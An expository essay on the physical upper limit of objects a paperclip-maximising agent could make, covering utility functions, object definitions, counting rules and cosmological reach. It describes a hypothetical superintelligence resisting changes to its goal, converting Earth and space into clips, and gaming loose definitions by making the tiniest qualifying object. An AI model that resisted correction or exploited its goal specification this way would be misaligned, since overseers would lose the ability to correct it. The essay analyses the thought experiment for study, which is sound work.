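# Physical limits on how many objects an optimising agent can make

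## What it means for an agent to maximise a count

An optimising agent is a system that chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve some goal. People and firms fit that description loosely, and some computer programs fit it closely. If the goal depends only on how many objects of some kind exist or have existed, the system is a count-pursuing agent. The usual example of such an object is a paperclip, but it could also be a diamond or a mind. Each object takes matter and energy to make, and no agent can gather an unlimited supply of either, so there is a maximum number it could reach, called the object cap. A few measurements and some division give a rough estimate of the cap. Economists and philosophers have made similar estimates of how much growth or value the future could hold. The cap also affects which risks a count-pursuing agent would have reason to take.

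### The paperclip maximiser

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Its sole goal could be something completely arbitrary, such as manufacturing as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to alter that goal. Later in the paper, he described how a well-meaning team of programmers might create such a machine by making a big mistake in designing its goal system. The machine would turn first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

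Bostrom's argument does not depend on paperclips. He chose a goal that no sensible person would hold to show that great intelligence does not bring sensible goals with it, and that whoever builds such a machine should choose its goal carefully. He also explained why the machine would not abandon its goal. An agent whose top goal is X judges every option by how it affects X. Turning itself into an agent that wants Y instead would make X less likely, so it would judge that a bad option.

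According to *Squiggle maximizer*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also described a machine like Bostrom's on a mailing list, and has since objected to the usual reading of it. In the version he intended, the designers don't ask for clips. They give the machine some other goal, but its internal processes settle on a different one that looks arbitrary to humans, such as collecting as many tiny molecular squiggles as it can. The disagreement is about where the goal comes from, which doesn't affect how much matter the machine could get hold of. But a squiggle is so much lighter than a clip that the same matter would yield far more squiggles.

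An instruction to make "as many as possible" sets no quantity at which the job is done. A factory with an order for a million clips can stop when it has filled the order, but a machine with Bostrom's goal has a reason to keep making clips until it runs out of material. Bostrom gave no figure, and his warning did not need one. But the phrase does pick out a definite number, at least once someone has specified what counts as a clip and over what period.

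### Utility, expected utility and bounds

To work out what such an agent would choose, decision theorists give it a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, makes utility proportional to the number of clips multiplied by the number of seconds each clip lasts, whereas Bostrom's rule counts clips manufactured. For simplicity, the examples here let utility depend only on *n*, the number of clips the agent ends up with.

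Few actions have a certain result, so the agent also needs a way to compare gambles. The standard method is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, explain why ranking the outcomes is not enough. Suppose someone prefers a 1% chance of A to the certainty of B. A ranking shows that A is better than B, but not by how much. If getting neither has a utility of zero, A's utility must be more than a hundred times B's to match this preference. Only the relative sizes of the differences between utilities matter so, as Sandberg and Manheim note, doubling every utility or adding 17 to each does not change the agent's choices.

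Suppose an agent's utility equals the number of clips, U(*n*) = *n*, and it can choose between three clips for certain and a coin toss that gives ten clips on heads and none on tails. The three clips have a utility of 3 and the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 10 = 5, so the agent takes the toss. This utility function is unbounded, meaning that for any value, some number of clips has a higher utility.

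Bounded utility never exceeds some fixed value, however many objects there are. For example, U(*n*) = *n*/(*n* + 1) approaches 1 but never reaches it. Three clips are now worth 0.75 and ten are worth about 0.91. An agent with this function still prefers ten clips to three when both are certain. But the toss is worth only half of 0.91, or about 0.45, so the agent keeps the three clips.

A utility function can have diminishing returns without being bounded. U(*n*) = √*n* has no upper limit, although each further clip adds less. An agent with this function also turns down the toss for ten clips, since half of √10 is about 1.58 and √3 is about 1.73, but it accepts once the prize exceeds twelve clips. The agent with the bounded function refuses at any prize, because half of a number below 1 can never reach 0.75.

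### The formula

The estimate of the object cap rests on one line of arithmetic:

N = M × f / m

Here N is the number of objects, m is the mass of a single object, and M is the mass of ordinary matter within the agent's reach. Ordinary, or baryonic, matter is made of protons and neutrons and is the only kind known to form objects. The fraction of M that ends up in finished objects is f. The rest is overhead, meaning fuel, machinery and waste. As written, the formula assumes that the agent uses each kilogram only once.

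The two best-known wordings of the thought experiment imply rather different values of f. In 2003 Bostrom had the machine filling space with factories. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), in the passage that Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* quotes, has it converting "increasingly large chunks of the observable universe into paperclips". Read literally, a cosmos of factories has a low f and a cosmos of clips has an f close to 1. An agent that cares only about clips would presumably want to melt down the factories too before it finished, as far as it could do so without losing more than it gained. (The word "observable" is too generous as well, since astronomers can see much further than any traveller from Earth could ever go.)

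Numbers of this size are easiest to write as powers of ten. 10^24 means a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and 10^−3 means one thousandth. Multiplying two powers of ten means adding their exponents, and dividing them means subtracting the second exponent from the first. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the number by ten, a factor physicists call an order of magnitude.

The Earth makes a convenient first case. Its mass is about 6 × 10^24 kilograms. A paperclip weighs roughly one gram, or 10^−3 kilograms. If every scrap of the planet became clips, so that f = 1, the result would be

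N = 6 × 10^24 × 1 / 10^−3 = 6 × 10^27 clips.

That is the count with no losses. If nine tenths of the planet were used for overhead, f would be 0.1 and the count would drop to 6 × 10^26.

An estimate of N that could be wrong by a factor of ten is good enough for most purposes here, because each input multiplies or divides the result, so an error in an input changes N by the same factor. If a clip really weighs half a gram rather than one gram, N doubles. Misjudging all three inputs by a factor of two, each in the direction that inflates N, would make the answer eight times too large. By comparison, replacing the Earth with the Milky Way, at the 3 × 10^42 kilograms that Sandberg and Manheim use, multiplies M by 5 × 10^17. Finding the size of the reachable region therefore improves the estimate far more than weighing a clip more accurately.

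### Who has made such estimates

Estimates of this kind began as an argument about economic growth. The economist Robin Hanson had claimed that growth at familiar rates could not last another ten thousand years, because people would run out of useful things to learn about arranging atoms and the speed of light would limit the supply of new ones. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, objected on Econlib (2009) that economics is about value and has little to do with matter. He asked why an economy should not keep growing forever inside simulations once virtual reality works.

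In *Limits To Growth*, a September 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson considered a world of about ten billion people whose economy doubles every fifteen years. In ten thousand years, that economy would double some 667 times, growing by a factor of about 10^200. He estimated that the galaxy, which holds most of the mass within a million light years, contains roughly 10^70 atoms. Each atom would then have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Slower growth would only postpone the problem, since an economy that doubled once a century would still grow by a factor of about 10^3010 in a million years.

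Fitting 10^140 worthwhile lives into an atom seemed physically impossible to Hanson. Caplan had suggested that fewer people might instead live unimaginably well, and Hanson tested this idea using expected utility. Imagine someone at subsistence income whose utility is the square root of income. They can move for certain to today's world average, which Hanson put at twenty times subsistence, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and win a living standard 10^140 times subsistence if every die comes up 1. With subsistence income set at 1, the sure move has a utility of √20, about 4.5. The prize has a utility of 10^70, and a 10^−69 chance of it adds 10 to expected utility, so the person should roll the dice. Hanson thought that no experience available to humans is good enough to justify such a choice.

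Caplan replied on Econlib (2009) by imagining a universe that contains one person and one virtual reality machine, inside which whatever the person thinks happens. He asked why we shouldn't call that person's living standard infinitely higher than ours. Hanson responded by asking what the person would pay for it, and whether they would really stake half their income on an arbitrarily small chance of playing god. Hanson kept the argument in his later book *The Age of Em* but qualified it. In the passage that appears in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he says that growth by a factor of 10^3000 seems impossible "at least for value gains of human-like psychologies".

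That qualification matters for count-pursuing agents, which need not have human-like psychologies. Hanson allowed in 2009 that it might be possible to design creatures that value things so steeply. An agent with U(*n*) = *n* values each additional clip as much as the last, so limits on how much enjoyment a mind can hold do not apply to it. Caplan's objection does not apply either unless the goal counts simulated clips, because otherwise a simulated clip is no substitute for a real one. Only the part of the dispute about atoms remains, and it concerns a limit on how many clips the agent can make.

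Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Manheim extended the argument from growth to value of every kind. They reasoned that an expanding civilisation can occupy at most a sphere whose radius grows at the speed of light, so the matter it holds increases no faster than the cube of the time elapsed. Any steady percentage growth eventually exceeds that rate. At 2% a year, the world economy would be 10^860 times its present size after 100,000 years. They priced the whole Milky Way as plutonium, at $5.24 a milligram, and got about $1.5 × 10^49. Reaching that sum over the same period from $50 quadrillion, their estimate of the present value of everything humanity will produce, would take a return of only 0.075% a year. They concluded more broadly that the value at stake in any decision is finite, provided that current physics is broadly right.

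Sandberg and Manheim used the formula, without naming it, to calculate how many people or bananas the galaxy's mass would make. At 70 kilograms a person, and ignoring the need for air and food, it would make 4 × 10^40 people. At 150 grams each, it would make 2 × 10^43 bananas. They use bananas to answer some philosophers who hold that one good can be infinitely better than another, so that no quantity of blueberries would make up for the loss of a single banana. Sandberg and Manheim reply that a finite universe has room for only so many blueberries. If a banana's value is one greater than that of all the blueberries there could ever be, the utility function yields the same choices without using infinity. They put the maximum at 3 × 10^45 blueberries. At the half gram they assume for each berry, the division gives 6 × 10^45, so their figure is too low by a factor of two, but this doesn't affect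 their argument.

Their choice of M makes a bigger difference. The 3 × 10^42 kilograms include dark matter, which nobody knows how to turn into bananas. By their own figure, only about 6.5% is ordinary matter, or roughly 2 × 10^41 kilograms, which reduces the count to 1.3 × 10^42 bananas. Hanson's 10^70 atoms also looks high, since 2 × 10^41 kilograms of hydrogen is only about 10^68 atoms. His argument still holds after the correction, because an atom that has to support 10^142 people is no more absurd than one that has to support 10^140. The correction matters more for an object count, because an agent with a hundredth of the atoms makes a hundredth of the clips.

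## Deciding what counts as one object

The definition of a clip affects the object cap far more than any error in weighing an ordinary one. If the goal sets no minimum size, the agent can make clips much lighter than any in a stationery cupboard. Take the mass of the Earth again, 6 × 10^24 kilograms with no overhead, and divide it into clips of three sizes:

| What counts as a clip | Mass of one clip (kg) | Clips from the Earth's mass |
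|---|---|---|
| An ordinary one-gram steel clip | 10^−3 | 6 × 10^27 |
| A steel clip weighing one microgram | 10^−9 | 6 × 10^33 |
| A clip-shaped structure of 1,000 iron atoms | 9.3 × 10^−23 | 6.5 × 10^46 |

A microgram paperclip of the usual proportions would be about a third of a millimetre long. A thousand atoms would make a wire three atoms wide, three atoms deep and about 110 atoms long.

Shrinking the clip from one gram (top row) to a thousand atoms (bottom row) multiplies the count by about 10^19. Replacing the Earth with all the ordinary matter in the Milky Way, about 2 × 10^41 kilograms, multiplies it by only 3 × 10^16. An agent using only the Earth could therefore make about 300 times as many thousand-atom clips as an agent using the whole galaxy could make one-gram clips.

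### The smallest thing that passes

If every clip earns one point, whatever its size, the agent does best by making the lightest and easiest to make thing that still counts. More generally, suppose a clip of mass m earns s(m) points. A mass M of such clips earns M × s(m)/m points, so the agent should choose the size that earns the most points per kilogram.

A commenter on *the hard limits of hard nanotech*, a LessWrong discussion of molecular machinery, asked whether the quality of a clip might matter, or whether numbers would outweigh it once an object qualified. Under the formula, rewarding quality removes the incentive to make clips smaller only if points rise at least in proportion to mass. If points rise with the square root of mass, a clip a quarter as heavy earns half the points, but the agent can make four times as many clips and so doubles its total.

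Definitions written for ordinary purposes leave plenty of room for an agent to raise its count by making smaller objects. The US Department of Commerce's *Antidumping Duty Order* (1994) put an extra import tax on certain Chinese paper clips. It covers clips "wholly of wire of base metal", with wire between 0.64 and 1.91 millimetres thick, "regardless of physical configuration, except as specifically excluded" (Federal Register, 2017). The definition sets a minimum thickness for the wire but no minimum length. A one-millimetre snippet of the thinnest steel wire that qualifies weighs about 2.5 milligrams, so a gram of steel would make 400 of them. A customs officer would object that a snippet isn't a paper clip, and the order does use that term, but the officer would be relying on common sense that an agent pursuing a high count need not share.

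An agent that wanted a high count would look for borderline objects to include. Importers have the opposite incentive, since they pay less if their products don't count. A customs message on CustomsMobile (2018) records that ACCO Brands asked the Commerce Department to rule on its butterfly clips. The department decided that they fell outside the order, which excludes all butterfly clips.

A similar dispute arose over smiles. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed giving a superintelligence hard-wired recognition of human facial expressions, voices and body language. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky recalls objecting that Hibbard's machine would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley-faces. Hibbard replied that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build recognition more accurate than a human's, and that molecular pictures would certainly not fool it. He may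 be right about the accuracy, but a machine that could tell molecular smiles from human ones could still prefer the molecular kind if its goal gave a point for either.

### Material, function and durability

A minimum weight would rule out objects of only a thousand atoms, although any particular minimum is somewhat arbitrary. Any other conditions in the definition would also affect the count.

Requiring steel matches what most people mean by a paperclip and rules out clip-shaped pieces of ice or rock. It also shrinks the supply, because iron makes up only about a third of the Earth's mass. The planet would yield roughly 2 × 10^27 one-gram clips unless the agent turned other elements into iron. A looser rule about material can admit odd objects. In *Would you be open to help working through the problem?*, a forum exchange about what makes something a clip, one commenter imagined defining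 it as elaborately structured metal that keeps valuable information in order. The commenter pointed out that if "metal" means any element heavier than hydrogen, a human brain with a good memory might fit the definition better than a paperclip does.

Requiring the clip to work is perhaps the most natural condition, because clips are for holding paper. It rules out both of the smaller sizes in the table, since neither could grip two ordinary sheets. If the lightest working clip weighed a tenth of a gram, the Earth would yield 6 × 10^28 of them, about eighteen orders of magnitude below the thousand-atom count. But the condition doesn't define "paper", and an agent free to do so could shrink the sheets along with the clips. If each clip had to be holding paper in order to count, the agent would have to make the paper as well. Two sheets of A4 office paper weigh about ten grams, so a one-gram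 clip would use eleven grams of material, though the agent would presumably cut the sheets into scraps to use less.

A clip should also stay a clip for some time, which is harder to guarantee at very small sizes. *The hard limits of hard nanotech* discusses an argument by Richard Jones, the author of *Soft Machines*, that a very small diamond sphere would not stay diamond throughout, because a layer or two of carbon atoms at its surface would rearrange into graphite. A commenter replied with the example of adamantane, a molecule whose ten carbon atoms are arranged as in diamond, with hydrogen atoms capping the outside. It is stable enough to melt at 270°C and crystallise again as it cools. So a tiny structure can be durable, but only with the right chemistry. An iron thread three atoms thick might well not keep its shape, so the bottom row of the table is the least certain.

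### Three counting rules

How long a clip must last depends on what the agent counts. It could count the clips that exist at one time (the standing stock), all the clips ever made (the cumulative count), or object-years, which are the number of clips multiplied by the years they exist.

Suppose the agent has enough wire for ten clips. Every January for five years it bends the wire into ten clips, and every December it melts them down. There are never more than ten clips at once, so the standing stock is 10. The agent has made 50 clips in total. Ignoring the time the wire spends in the furnace, there were ten clips in each of the five years, which makes 50 object-years.

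The last two figures agree only because each clip lasts exactly one year. Object-years equal the cumulative count multiplied by the average lifetime in years, so a different schedule separates them:

| What the agent does over five years | Standing stock | Cumulative count | Object-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes ten clips and leaves them alone | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Remakes them every year | 10 | 50 | 50 |
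| Remakes them every month | 10 | 600 | 50 |

An agent that maximises the cumulative count has a reason to destroy its clips and remake them as often as its energy supply allows. For an agent that maximises object-years, remaking intact clips is a waste, because the wire adds no object-years while it is in the furnace. An agent that cares only about the largest standing stock needs all its clips to exist at the same moment, and can let them fall apart afterwards. N = M × f / m gives the standing stock, but the other two totals also depend on time.

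Bostrom's rule is a cumulative count, and Yudkowsky's clip-seconds are object-years in a smaller unit. But *Paperclip maximizer* opens with a simpler version, the greatest number of clips existing, which is a standing stock. An agent choosing between a million clips for a second and a thousand clips for a year would pick the million to maximise its largest standing stock, but the thousand to maximise object-years. The LessWrong wiki entry for Yudkowsky's squiggle maximiser refers to the number of squiggles "in its collection". Read literally, this adds ownership to the definition, so the agent could raise its score by seizing existing squiggles.

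### Tiny clips against huge ones

One forum post, which its author later called a joke, argued that nobody could really maximise paperclips, whatever their size. The smallest clip would be a wire one atom wide and would stop being a clip as soon as one atom moved out of place. Cosmic rays and ordinary decay would keep breaking such clips, so the agent would have to leave repair machines everywhere or abandon a growing heap of waste. Giant clips would last much longer, but one as massive as the Moon would collapse under its own gravity. The author guessed that the largest possible clip would be about the size of Australia or a large island. Even clips of that size would attract one another and collide unless the agent spread them far apart. Ordinary clips would gather into planets with molten cores. From this the author concluded that Bostrom's thought experiment had no bearing on reality.

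The commenters made the stronger case. One replied that maximising means going up to the limit, so limits on size and stability only determine what the maximum is. Another said that the agent could include protecting its clips in the plan. A third compared the agent to an autopilot, which can fly an "optimal flight path" without wondering what one is. The agent's actual goal will already determine what counts as a paperclip, however vague the phrase "maximise paperclips" is to people trying to predict its behaviour.

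The case for giant clips also fails when we count object-years. Without repairs, a mass M of steel made into clips of mass m that each last L years gives (M/m) × L object-years, so doubling a clip's mass helps only if it more than doubles the clip's lifetime. The steel in a single clip of 10^18 kilograms, the mass of a steel ball about 60 kilometres across, would make 10^21 one-gram clips. If those lasted one year each, the giant clip would have to survive for 10^21 years to match them, which is tens of billions of times the present age of the universe. Durability gives the agent a reason to avoid the flimsiest clips, but hardly a reason to make giant ones.

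### When the goal is an amount

That post also considers a different kind of goal, increasing the universe's "paperclip-ness" instead of the number of clips. Some goods, such as water and gold, are measured by amount, and dividing them into more pieces doesn't produce more of them.

The clearest example is an agent that wants as much diamond as possible. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) set the problem of specifying such an agent, even given far more computing power than anyone could build. He wanted a goal defined precisely enough to show that directing an AI is difficult even when the goal is simple. He measures the amount of diamond by the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The agent's utility applies the object-years rule to these atoms by adding up the time each one spends in that state, as recorded by a clock travelling with it.

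A carbon atom weighs about 2 × 10^−26 kilograms, so an Earth's mass of carbon contains 3 × 10^50 of them. Nearly all would count if the agent made large crystals. Smaller crystals would lower the total, because atoms at the surface have fewer than four carbon neighbours. In a crystal of a thousand atoms, roughly three in ten would not count. None of the ten carbon atoms in adamantane would count, since each is bonded to at least one hydrogen atom. An agent that counted separate diamonds might still favour adamantane.

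The definition includes some things nobody would call diamond. Neopentane, a gas at room temperature, has a central carbon atom bonded to four other carbons, so one in five of its carbon atoms counts. This is harmless as long as carbon is the scarce ingredient, because almost five times as many of the same carbon atoms would count in a large crystal.

Other gaps are harder to close. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* asks whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than the most common form of carbon but bonds in the same way, should count as carbon. It also imagines programmers who know about atoms but not what is inside them, and who build an agent that can only consider worlds in which atoms are fundamental. When experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects, the simplest explanation open to the agent is that a giant computer, itself built from fundamental atoms, is simulating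 them. The agent would try to make diamonds in the imagined world outside the simulation, and it is unclear what it would do in ours. The amount of carbon such an agent could reach would therefore not predict how much diamond it made.

### Whether a simulated clip counts

One commenter on *The hard limits of hard nanotech* claimed that Clippy, a forum character who posed as a paperclip maximiser, would fill the universe with computronium and use it to simulate universes full of paperclips. Computronium is a hypothetical material that computes as efficiently as matter can. The commenter thought that humans would probably fill the universe with it too, to simulate people having fun, and that the two sides could then agree to give part of their computing power to each other's simulations.

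Another commenter doubted that Clippy would settle for simulated clips. People might accept a simulated life because they identify themselves with their thoughts, but a clip has no thoughts to preserve. Someone then suggested shaping the computronium like paperclips, so that it could count as clips and also simulate more of them. The reply was that material that has to compute can probably be made into clips less efficiently than material that doesn't. If only physical clips count, this reply seems right, and the proposed deal would be worthless to Clippy.

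One argument for counting simulations is that some objects might consist of a pattern or process rather than a particular material. This is at least arguable for minds but much less plausible for paperclips, since a simulated clip can't hold real paper. Counting simulated clips would replace the limit on matter with a limit on computation. It would also bring back the problem of the smallest thing that qualifies, because the definition would have to say how detailed a simulation must be. Without a minimum, the agent could leave out the atoms, then the shape, and finally keep only a running total. If storing a number counted as having that many clips, the agent could pass every figure in the first table with a few dozen bytes, since 333 bits are enough to store the number 10^100.

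## Estimating how much of the universe the agent can reach

An agent that makes physical clips needs matter, and the amount it can collect depends on how far it can travel. If space were not expanding, the agent could keep travelling forever, and its supply could grow as the cube of elapsed time, the fastest rate Sandberg and Manheim allow. They add that the expansion of space eventually halts this growth if the standard model of cosmology is correct. In that model, galaxies are moving apart at an accelerating rate, and most of those we can see are already too far away for anything leaving Earth to reach.

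### Why accelerating expansion limits travel

Cosmologists describe the expansion with a scale factor, a(t), which is the distance between two far-apart galaxies at time t divided by the distance between them today. It equals 1 now and will equal 2 when that distance has doubled. Individual galaxies don't grow, and neither do groups and clusters of galaxies, because gravity holds them together.

Dividing a distance by the scale factor gives the comoving distance, which is the distance measured on today's scale. On a map drawn in comoving distances the galaxies stay almost still while light appears to slow down. Once distances have doubled, a light year of travel crosses only half a light year on the map. In a short time dt, light covers a comoving distance of c dt / a(t), where c is its speed. Adding up all these steps gives the furthest distance that a signal leaving today can ever reach:

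χ = c ∫ dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future

This sum can be finite even though the time is infinite. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) uses the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, in which dark energy drives the accelerating expansion of space. Nobody knows what dark energy is, but in this model its density stays the same as space expands. Matter thins out, so dark energy comes to dominate, and distances eventually double every 12 billion years.

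Suppose the distances between faraway galaxies were already doubling every 12 billion years, as they will in the long run. Light leaving now would cover about 8.7 billion light years of comoving distance in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, and 2.2 billion in the 12 billion after that. Each distance is half the one before, so the total would never exceed 17.3 billion light years. Space is now expanding proportionally faster than it will in the long run, and if today's rate lasted, the limit would be only 14.4 billion. The true limit must lie between these two figures, and Ord's full calculation gives 16.5 billion light years.

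The sum can be finite even if the expansion is not exponential. It depends on w, the ratio of pressure to energy density for whatever dominates the universe. Ordinary matter has a w of 0, and dark energy of constant density has a w of −1. In *String Theory and Quintessence*, Hellerman, Kaloper and Susskind consider universes dominated by something with a constant w greater than −1. The scale factor then grows as t^p, where p = 2/[3(1 + w)]. The integral of 1/t^p out to infinity is finite if p is greater than 1, which requires w to be less than −1/3. With w = −2/3, for instance, the scale factor grows as t² and the integral converges. With w = −1/3, the scale factor grows as t and the integral grows without limit, as the logarithm of t.

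The t² case shows that expansion slower than exponential can put some galaxies permanently beyond the reach of light, although Davis (2026), in *The Expanding Universe*, says the expansion must approach at least an exponential rate. Acceleration alone is not quite enough. *The Acceleration of the Universe, a Challenge for String Theory* gives the condition as w remaining below −1/3 for all future time, and strictly it must remain below by some fixed margin. If the scale factor grew as t × ln t, the expansion would accelerate forever, but the acceleration would keep weakening and light could eventually reach any galaxy.

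### The affectable and the observable universe

Cosmologists call the boundary at 16.5 billion light years the event horizon. Ord calls the region inside it the affectable universe, because a signal leaving Earth now could eventually affect anything within it and nothing beyond.

He also derives its radius by subtraction. If the integral starts at the Big Bang instead of today, it gives 62.9 billion light years, the greatest comoving distance that light can ever cover. Light that set out at the Big Bang and is arriving at Earth today has covered 46.4 billion of them. If it carried on past Earth, it would travel alongside a signal leaving now, so both have the same distance left to go:

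62.9 − 46.4 = 16.5 billion light years

The observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach us, has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. Ord complains that many discussions treat this radius as the limit on everything, including travel. The affectable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light years. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, and (16.5/46.4)³ is about 0.045, so less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe are affectable. Using the observable universe to calculate the object cap therefore gives an answer about 22 times too large.

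Some galaxies we could never reach are still visible because their light set out billions of years ago, when they were much closer. Astronomers can tell which ones are out of range by their redshift, a measure of how much the expansion has stretched their light. Ord and Davis both place the horizon at a redshift of about 1.8, where light arrives with its wavelength nearly tripled. Friedman, Kaiser and Gallicchio (2013), in *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events*, get 1.87 from the Planck satellite's first results. The Hubble Space Telescope's Extreme Deep Field, a photograph of very distant galaxies, includes some about 6 billion light years away and others as far as 30 billion. Ord notes that we can never reach most of the places in it.

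Galaxies 14.4 billion light years away are receding from us at the speed of light, but a signal we send can still reach some galaxies beyond that distance. This is possible because space also stretches between us and the signal, which adds to the speed at which the signal moves away from us. Writers often assume that no signal could catch these galaxies, but stopping at 14.4 billion light years would also make the estimate wrong, by leaving out about a third of the affectable volume.

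All this applies to one-way trips. If the agent has to come back, it can travel no farther than 8.2 billion light years out, even at light speed. That leaves it an eighth of the one-way volume and about 2 billion galaxies. This smaller region is the relevant one if the agent's goal requires it to bring all its clips together in one place.

Most agents that pursue a count would not need to hear back from their settlements. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how much of a spreading civilisation could ever report back to its home galaxy. If it spreads at nearly the speed of light, settlements in seven eighths of its final volume can never get a signal home. Olson points out that these settlements would be worthless to a superintelligence that cared only about events in its home galaxy. But an agent that wants paperclips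 to exist anywhere values one it will never hear about as much as one nearby.

### How speed changes the reach

No factory or probe can travel at the speed of light, so the agent's reachable region is smaller than the affectable universe. Olson gives a simple rule for an agent that keeps up a constant average speed. If v is that speed as a fraction of light's, the agent covers v times the comoving distance that light covers in the same time, so its reach is

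R = v × R_max

where R_max is the reach of light. Olson puts R_max at 16.6 billion light years, using slightly different values for the expansion from Ord's. The volume shrinks with the cube of the speed. As Ord notes, an agent that can manage only a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a thousandth as much matter.

A coasting probe travels less far than this rule predicts, because the expansion of the universe reduces its momentum and it slows down relative to the galaxies it passes. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated that coasting probes launched at 50%, 80% and 99% of light speed would reach 1.24, 2.33 and 4.09 billion parsecs (a parsec is 3.26 light years). The table compares those distances with the constant-speed rule, using an R_max of 16.5 billion light years. Percentages are shares of the affectable volume.

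| Launch speed | Reach at constant speed (billion light years) | Reach when coasting (billion light years) | Bright galaxies within coasting reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 8.3 (12.5%) | 4.0 (1.5%) | 116 million |
| 80% | 13.2 (51%) | 7.6 (10%) | 762 million |
| 99% | 16.3 (97%) | 13.3 (53%) | 4.13 billion |

Some of the gap between the two distance columns is due to older measurements. Armstrong and Sandberg used values for the expansion that would let even light reach only about 15.5 billion light years. The rest comes from coasting, which shortens the range of slow probes far more than that of fast ones. By the time distances between galaxies have doubled, a coasting probe has lost half its momentum. One that left at half the speed of light is then travelling at about 28% of it, but one that left at 99% is still travelling at 96%, because close to the speed of light a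 large change in momentum makes little difference to speed.

An agent could avoid most of this loss by stopping along the way and accelerating again. In Olson's model, every newly settled galaxy launches craft towards every galaxy within a certain range, and simulations suggest that the frontier then advances at a nearly constant speed. Ord expects the stops to take little time compared with the journeys, since galaxies are typically millions of light years apart. Armstrong and Sandberg preferred to send probes directly to every target, partly because a zigzag route is longer and the furthest galaxies are moving out of range. A coasting probe also needs less fuel to brake when it arrives. The constant-speed column is the better guide for an agent that prioritises speed and can rebuild its launch equipment wherever it stops.

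Neither column is very useful for very slow craft. The calculations assume that matter is spread evenly, which is roughly true over distances of more than about 300 million light years. A craft must travel at about 2% of the speed of light to get that far. For slower craft, the result depends on which galaxies are nearby, and a craft travelling at less than about 0.2% of the speed of light may not escape the Milky Way.

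### Why volume is a better measure than galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg found about 4 billion galaxies within range of their fastest probes, while Ord puts 20 billion in the affectable universe. His region has 1.9 times the volume of theirs, but the larger part of the difference comes from what they counted. Armstrong and Sandberg included only "bright" galaxies, of which they assumed 1.7 × 10^11 in the observable universe. Ord used a later estimate of 0.0009 galaxies for every cube of space a million light years on each side, which is about 2.4 times as many. This gave him 17.5 billion, which he rounded to 20 billion because the density is uncertain. (Armstrong and Sandberg's totals are also about a tenth higher than their own distances and density imply, a much smaller discrepancy.)

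The number of galaxies, like the number of paperclips, depends on how small one can be and still count. If astronomers discovered many faint dwarf galaxies, that number would rise sharply and the average galaxy would, as Ord says, become less impressive, but the agent would have hardly any more matter.

It is safer to multiply the volume of the region by the average density of matter. A sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years has a volume of

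4/3 × π × (1.65 × 10^10)³ ≈ 1.9 × 10^31 cubic light years.

Today's density is the right one to use, even though the agent will not reach most of the region for billions of years, because the volume is also measured on today's scale and the matter inside a comoving sphere stays inside it, apart from small local movements. For an agent that travels at a constant speed, we multiply the volume by v³, where v is the agent's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the reachable volume is 2.4 × 10^30 cubic light years.

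### What the agent loses by waiting

Every year that the agent puts off leaving, light loses a year's travel, so the radius of the affectable universe shrinks by one light year. The fraction of the volume lost is three times the fraction of the radius lost:

3 × 1 / (1.65 × 10^10) ≈ 1.8 × 10^−10

Each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in about five and a half billion of the total, which Ord rounds to one in five billion. Ord calculates that a delay of a million years loses 0.02% of the galaxies, a hundred million years about 2%, a billion years about 20%, and ten billion years about 80%. After roughly 150 billion years the agent could no longer leave the Local Group, the 55 galaxies, including our own, that gravity binds together. The percentages are almost the same for slower craft, because the reachable region shrinks in proportion to the affectable one.

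These figures give an agent that wants the largest possible count little reason to hurry. Ord argues that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by even one part in five billion. The true threshold is lower, because volume depends on the cube of speed, and an improvement of one part in 16.5 billion is enough to offset the delay. An agent that could raise its speed from 50% to 51% of light speed by waiting would reach more of the universe even if it waited 300 million years. The same reasoning favours delay if it makes the launch more likely to succeed, though an agent that counts object-years would also have to consider the objects it could have had in the meantime.

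The agent would finish most of its travelling fairly early in the universe's history. At any constant speed, it would get to half the galaxies it could ever reach within 30 billion years and 99% of them within 100 billion. Some of today's smallest stars will burn for trillions of years, so the agent would arrive at almost all of these galaxies while stars were still shining.

### Sharing the region with rivals

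The estimates so far assume that nobody else is competing for the matter. An alien civilisation, or an agent built by one, might also be expanding. Each would stop where it met the other, unless one could take over the other's territory. Olson leaves such collisions out of the calculation but considers them quite likely, depending on how much one trusts arguments that treat our place in history as evidence about how common civilisations are.

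Hanson and three colleagues built a model on such an argument in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They assume that intelligent life appears only after several unlikely steps, so it should become more common as planets get older. Since many stars will last far longer than the Sun, humanity would then seem to have appeared strangely early. The model's explanation is that expanding civilisations eventually fill the available space and prevent new ones from arising, so every civilisation has to appear before then.

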